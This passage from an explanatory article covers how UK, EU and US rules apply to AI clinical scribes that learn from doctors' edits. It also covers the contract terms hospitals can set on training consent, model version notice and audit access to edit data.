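A plan for a scribe might allow retraining every three months on edits that had passed a check against the transcript. It would set limits on unsupported statements and omissions, and the vendor could not release a version under the plan if it exceeded them. Most scribe vendors don't need such a plan, but the format would suit a contract with a hospital.

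**United Kingdom.** Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, a product that summarizes with generative AI is likely to be a medical device, unlike one that only transcribes. Scribes that draft notes are therefore likely to be medical devices, and NHS England expects such products to be registered at least as Class I, the lowest-risk class. However, makers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance with the rules. NHS safety standards also require both the maker and the organization using the software to assess its clinical risks, and to reconsider them when the software changes. A new model should therefore lead to a new risk assessment, but not necessarily to an independent test.

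**European Union.** Article 15(4) of the AI Act deals with feedback loops by name. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Whether this covers a scribe depends on its status under the EU's medical device rules:

| Status of the scribe | Outside body assesses it? | High-risk as a medical device under the AI Act? |
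|---|---|---|
| Not a medical device | No | No |
| Class I device | Generally no | No |
| Class IIa or higher | Yes | Yes |

Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in Class IIa or higher. A vendor that calls its product a documentation aid will prefer one of the first two rows, even though doctors later rely on the notes to make those decisions.

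Even for a high-risk scribe, the clause may not cover the usual way of learning from edits. A vendor that collects edits for six months and then releases a new version could argue that the released model never learns, since its weights stay fixed between versions. The record loop falls outside the clause even more clearly, because it needs no learning after release.

The rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices were due to apply in August 2027, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028. The Act also lets a maker have planned changes assessed in advance, much like the FDA's plans.

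### Lighter rules or stricter ones?

The US health department's technology office, which regulates electronic health records, has proposed dropping two requirements relevant to AI. The first is a "model card" that shows clinicians how an AI tool was developed and tested. The second is that record software be tested with doctors and nurses during its design. Public comment closed in February 2026, and the proposal was still pending in May, according to HealthDay.

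The administration argues that fewer requirements will bring more innovation and competition to a market where a 2022 study found that two vendors, Epic and Oracle Health, held more than 70% of hospital business. The administration also reports that few clinicians used the cards. Abridge's general counsel, Tim Hwang, broadly supports the proposal because it "accommodates the speed at which AI is evolving". Ryan Howells of Leavitt Partners, a firm that advises digital health companies, considers the old rules far too burdensome for makers of record systems.

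The American Hospital Association, by contrast, wants to keep the cards because hospitals have struggled to learn how AI tools were developed. The American College of Physicians warns that a lack of clarity could undermine clinicians' trust and increase liability costs. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, objects to weaker testing because confusing record software can lead to errors. He also points out that there is no federal safeguard for vetting scribes. Makers of record systems are divided. Leigh Burchell of Altera Digital Health, one such maker, says the proposal, as she reads it, would still require the user tests but would no longer require companies to report the results.

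In its *Testimony on 26-S 2570* (2026), the ACLU of Rhode Island argued for stricter rules on notice and supported the bill as a safeguard against improper use of AI in a critical area.

Low use by clinicians is a weak reason to drop the cards. A doctor between patients has little reason to read about training data, but the staff who choose a hospital's software do. Still, the cards would not settle much about learning from edits. They are designed for tools that advise clinicians, so they may not cover a scribe that only drafts notes. A general description of the training data also would not show, for example, that version 12 of a scribe invents more blood results than version 11. A rule to address that problem would require vendors to report test results for each update. Opponents of the proposal to drop the cards are mostly defending something less specific.

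### What a hospital can require by contract

With so little outside checking in the US, hospitals have to get much of their protection from the vendor. They have reason to, since JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules* warns that organizations remain accountable for the AI they use and can't assume that compliance is the vendor's job.

**Consent to training.** The contract can set separate terms for audio, transcripts, drafts and edits, and distinguish a model for one hospital from a model for all customers. It can also specify who de-identifies the data and how. The hospital then has to make sure its notice to patients matches the contract. If the notice mentions only note-taking but the contract allows commercial training, the hospital risks the kind of claim that Allegheny now faces.

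Timing matters because training is hard to undo. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola class action means for companies* discusses a lawsuit against the maker of another conversation tool. The maker acknowledges in its privacy policy that it can't extract data from a model after training. If a patient withdraws consent after training, the vendor can therefore leave the visit out of the next model but can't remove it from the current one. The vendor should record which visits it used for each version, or it won't be able to exclude them from the next.

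A complete ban on training is the simplest protection against an Otter-style claim, but it would also prevent the vendor from learning from the hospital's corrections. A hospital that wants better drafts could limit training to data from patients who agree to it separately, though those patients may differ from the hospital's other patients.

The hospital can ask the vendor to put a version number on every draft and to give, say, 30 days' notice before introducing a new model. The notice should include test results for unsupported statements, omissions and serious errors on the kinds of visit the hospital handles. The vendor may have to release an urgent fix sooner and explain it afterward. The contract can give the hospital the right to delay an update or return to the earlier version. A vendor with hundreds of customers will resist keeping a separate version for each, so a limited right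 to delay is more realistic than a veto.

**Access to edit data.** To audit the scribe, a hospital needs the drafts, model versions and edit times in a form its own staff can analyze, kept long enough to compare several versions. Recordings are also useful for audits, but every extra month of storage adds to the privacy risk, so keeping a small random sample may be better than keeping everything. The contract should also state whether managers may use the edit log to judge individual doctors. Doctors who expect to be judged on their edits may edit differently, which would make the log less useful for improving the scribe.
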